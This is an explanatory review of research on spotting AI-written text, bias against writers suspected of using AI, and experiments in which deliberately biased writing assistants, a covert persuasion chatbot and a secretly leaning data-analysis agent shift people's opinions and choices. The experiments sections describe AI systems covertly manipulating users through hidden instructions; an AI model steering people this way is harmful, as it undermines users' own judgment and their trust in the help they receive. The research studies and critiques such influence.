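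To counter this, they proposed giving AI systems an "accent", a way of writing that people would naturally associate with a machine. This would remove the need for a notice on every message, but developers would have to choose to give up some of the human-sounding style that users may want.

These results are specific to the models tested. Nonsense and repetition were useful signs that GPT-2 or GPT-3 had written a text, but there is little reason to expect them in the same form from the much stronger systems of 2026. Readers have changed too, since many now see AI text every day.

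Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, found that people can get better at telling AI writing from human writing. They showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and asked which was human. Participants who learned after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy more closely. Those who got no feedback until the end made the most errors when they felt surest. At first, participants were wrong about how stiff and how readable AI writing would be.

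The two studies differ in more than the model. Milička and colleagues showed the texts side by side, which earlier research had found makes the task easier. They also used many genres, from fiction to blogs, and each participant saw 17 pairs, while the participants who got feedback in the earlier study saw only 12 profiles. GPT-4o ran at its least random setting, which may have made its patterns easier to learn. Because of these differences, comparing the two studies doesn't show that newer AI text is easier to spot. The Czech experiment does show that the earlier failure of feedback was not a general limit on human learning, but this doesn't tell us whether the skill lasts or carries over to another model.

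### Who comes under suspicion

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) examined whether readers' guesses about AI use are unfair to some social groups. They define "perceptual harm" as the harm people suffer when others think they used AI, whether or not they did.

Participants reviewed fictional freelance marketing writers, each with a name, a photo and a sample press release. They said whether they suspected AI use, rated the writing and said how likely they would be to hire the person. Of three experiments, one compared white men with white women, one compared them with Black men, and one compared them with men who had East or Southeast Asian names.

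The researchers expected men to attract more suspicion than women, and white men more than Black men, because people associate white men with technology. In the third comparison, they expected the Asian writers to attract more suspicion because readers would assume they were not native speakers and needed help. There was some evidence that readers were more suspicious of men and of writers who seemed foreign, but the experiment on race did not add to that evidence. After accounting for suspicion, Kadoma and colleagues found no evidence that any group received lower quality ratings or was less likely to be hired.

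Suspicion was associated with lower ratings and fewer recommendations to hire in every group. Researchers randomly assigned the name and photo each participant saw, so the comparison between groups is experimental. But they did not assign suspicion, and some participants may have suspected AI because they already thought the press release was bad. To measure the effect of suspicion alone on how people judge a writer, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen participants that AI wrote the sample, as Jakesch and colleagues did with Airbnb host profiles.

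## Experiments on writing assistants and opinions

The trust experiments examined how readers judge a text and its supposed author. Maurice Jakesch, who had led several of them, was also interested in how writing assistants affect writers. He suspected that people who use an assistant that favours one side of an issue might come to favour that side themselves.

Jakesch studied engineering, information technology and the philosophy of technology in Zurich, Hong Kong and Munich, then completed a doctorate at Cornell with a dissertation on the effects and risks of large language models. In May 2024 Bauhaus-Universität Weimar announced his appointment as a junior professor of computational social science, and he now runs a lab there. Naaman was probably his doctoral adviser, since their papers on detecting AI text and on co-writing list Naaman last, the position that usually goes to the senior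 researcher.

### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to join a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. Each had to write at least five sentences. A control group wrote without help. The other two groups had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, which suggested text arguing that social media is good for one group and that it is bad for the other. When a participant paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant displayed a continuation in grey. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

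To make the assistant take sides, the researchers put a hidden instruction before each participant's text, asking GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad). But when participants argued firmly for the opposite view, GPT-3 continued their argument, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. After that, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

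A separate group of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants in the control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. The researchers estimated that participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

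Some paid participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), posts written in under 160 seconds leaned 0.38 further toward the assistant's view than the control group's. But posts that took four to six minutes still leaned 0.20 further. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

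The researchers then surveyed participants' own opinions. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, compared with about 0.5 for the posts. Participants evidently wrote some things with the assistant that they did not adopt as their own views.

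No group used a neutral assistant, so simply using an assistant might have affected the answers. But that effect should have moved both assisted groups in the same direction, and they moved in opposite directions.

Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Of those who already agreed with it, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. These figures are approximate because the researchers asked about people's earlier views only at the end, after the assistant had slightly influenced their answers.

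Jakesch and colleagues called this kind of influence "latent persuasion". The tool makes some views easier to express than others, so nobody has to compose a persuasive message. The researchers tested only one topic, which they chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and they thought the shift in opinion was probably temporary.

### The 2026 experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell, led the follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with Jakesch and Naaman among the co-authors. The paper, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

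Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. The survey afterwards included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

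In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these issues and conservative on others. This time the researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. The control group's views did not change.

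Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". Those exposed to the biased assistant ended up, on average, almost half a point closer to its position than those who were not, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This could mean that most people moved a little or that a minority moved a full point or more.

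About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci expected a warning to help, since similar measures had worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote and told others right after. Neither message measurably reduced the shift.

That result is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit from warnings, which would have been hard to detect with the 1,097 participants divided among several conditions. Other kinds of preparation may work better, at least against other kinds of influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, as its title indicates. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might need a warning alongside each biased suggestion,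 while they are deciding what to write.

### Possible explanations for the shift

Participants did not choose their own conditions, and the earlier survey and the stable control group make it unlikely that opinions were drifting anyway.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the assistant influenced participants more than a static list of the same kind of material did. This is evidence against another explanation, that participants just learned new arguments. The researchers concluded that part of the effect comes from people working biased viewpoints into their own writing.

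But participants read the list before they started writing, while the assistant kept suggesting ways to continue their sentences as they wrote. Repetition or timing could therefore account for some of the difference.

About 30% of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted. This seems to conflict with the idea that writing changes people's opinions, but these users may have put the suggested points into their own words, which a count of accepted words would miss.

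The participants who didn't accept suggestions were also self-selected. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true in 2026, the non-accepters probably started further from the assistant's position than the average participant, so comparing them with the control group would understate how far they moved.

Williams-Ceci listed three psychological mechanisms that the experiments could not separate. Suppose someone who is unsure about fracking writes several sentences in its favour:

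- **Cognitive dissonance.** The writer is uncomfortable with having argued for something they don't believe, and adjusts the opinion they report to fit the text.
- **Self-perception.** The writer has no firm opinion to consult, so they look at what they wrote and infer that they must support fracking.
- **Biased scanning.** The arguments for fracking are fresh in the writer's memory when the survey arrives, and the arguments against it are not.

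The first two require the person to have written something favourable. Biased scanning could work on someone who only read the suggestions, so it best fits the people who didn't accept them. An experiment in which participants see suggestions but cannot insert them would help test this, especially if the researchers also checked for paraphrases.

The 2023 paper also considered deference, because most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable. However, their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

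### Assistants that nobody biased on purpose

In both studies the researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided. Commercial assistants can also have leanings, even though most have no hidden instruction to, for example, argue against the death penalty.

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured these leanings in eight models from late 2024. They combined 212 political issues with 1,000 templates for writing requests, all taken from real conversations with chatbots. They counted a position as a model's default stance if the model took it in at least half of its responses to neutrally worded requests. Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues.

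That is less alarming than it sounds, because "neutral" counted as a stance. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a default stance on 180 issues, but on 69 of them it was neutral or ambivalent. Some of the others were issues like domestic violence, on which few people would want balance.

Two of the issues also appeared in the co-writing experiments. GPT-4o-mini was among the most consistently neutral models on social media's impact on society, so an ordinary assistant of that period would probably not have reproduced the 2023 result. The models consistently leaned against the death penalty, while Democratic voters were almost evenly split. The biased assistant in the 2026 experiment also argued against the death penalty, so the experiment exaggerated an existing leaning on that issue.

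The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues for which Röttger and colleagues had voter data. Those data came from volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole. The models also closely resembled one another. If that is still true of newer models, using several assistants won't cancel out their leanings.

A model's leaning may matter less if the user already has a view. The models mostly argued for a position when asked to, although they often added a point for the other side. GPT-3 had also followed participants' opinions until Jakesch and colleagues stopped it from doing so. The people most exposed to an ordinary model's default leaning are therefore probably those who ask for text before making up their minds.

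Two studies of ordinary assistants fit this reading, although neither measured writers' political opinions afterwards. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in Britain write opinion paragraphs. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating of the issue, notes or full paragraph. Readers judged the AI-assisted versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up, the researchers warned some writers about this tendency, but the warning didn't change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

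By contrast, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) linked heavy use of an assistant to more neutral essays. In the study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so those with no strong view may have been more likely to let it write the essay.

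In the British study, the model always had the writer's position, which may explain why the two results seem contradictory. An assistant may well sharpen an opinion it receives and produce a noncommittal essay when it receives none.

Assistants can also change how people write about their own culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States do culturally specific writing tasks with and without AI suggestions. The abstract reports that the suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and gave Americans larger efficiency gains. Because the study examined a Western slant already present in the model, it is better evidence about everyday tools than the opinion experiments are. But the finding is about writing style, and Indian participants may have kept their own values.

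### A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

The co-writing experiments measured opinions soon after a single session, but real users return to the same assistant for months. Jakesch and colleagues expected repeated use to increase the influence, though a recent field experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

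| | Co-writing (2023) | Covert chatbot | Open persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Writes a post with suggestions | Uses a chatbot for their own purposes | Has a persuasive conversation |
| Exposure to the topic | Required | Only when it comes up | Required |
| Is the aim hidden? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shift in standard deviations | About 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.36 |

Co-writing hides its aim like the covert chatbot, but everyone has to deal with the issue, as in open persuasion. Its effect was about six times that of the covert chatbot, so hiding the aim probably doesn't explain why the chatbot's effect was so small. A more likely reason is that people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy. Co-writing also has people produce the argument themselves, which could add to its effect. The comparison is rough because the studies used different issues and survey questions.

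Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk of chatbots, because nobody has to have a persuasive conversation with one. The same criticism applies to the co-writing studies, in which participants had to write about the death penalty or social media, whereas most people ask an assistant for help with emails. The results are more relevant to people who write about politics, such as campaign staff, columnists or anyone answering a public consultation.

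Another experiment suggests that an AI's hidden leaning can strongly influence people's choices when it bears directly on their work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options at each step. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They may have accepted it without being convinced, as people can when they accept a suggested sentence.

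No one yet knows how long the co-writing effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the co-writing effect fades at a similar rate, a half-point shift would shrink to about a fifth of a point within a month, unless people kept using the same biased assistant on the same issue.

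### What Naaman wants done

In the 2023 paper, Naaman, Jakesch and their co-authors called for closer monitoring of the opinions built into language models. They pointed out that developers had tools to catch offensive text but nothing comparable for opinions. *IssueBench* has since provided part of what was missing. They also wanted a broader democratic debate about which opinions a well-designed model should express, and hoped that further research would help legislators prevent harmful uses. Relying on readers to do the monitoring was not promising, since the detection experiments had already found that people could barely distinguish AI text from human text.

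By March 2026 Naaman was more worried about deliberate bias. He called it "a very plausible scenario" in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, and said of the warnings that "nothing helped". He described biased autocomplete to Science News as "the subtlest of manipulations". That phrase fairly describes an assistant that someone has secretly set to take a side, but it fits less well when a model has picked up a bias that nobody chose.

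Naaman also told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". His experiments don't show that autocomplete could do this. They measured opinions on issues, not votes, and a campaign would need voters to write about the right subject with the biased assistant shortly before polling day.

As a precaution, he writes down his thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This may protect his thinking, but it is less likely to protect the finished text. Participants in the British study also wrote their own paragraphs first, but still preferred the AI's version 63% of the time.

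Naaman is now working on ways to check AI systems from outside. On 29 October 2026 he and five other Cornell researchers, led by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, received $10 million from the Laude Institute to build tools that support public debate. *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (2026) reports that one tool would test whether an AI system behaves as its makers or operators have declared. The project also includes assistants to help people express their views, according to the Laude Institute's *Rebuilding Trust In Civic Discourse*.

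Such a test could expose an assistant with a secret leaning, but one that declared its leaning would pass. In the 2026 experiment, people who knew about the bias shifted their opinions just as much as those who didn't.
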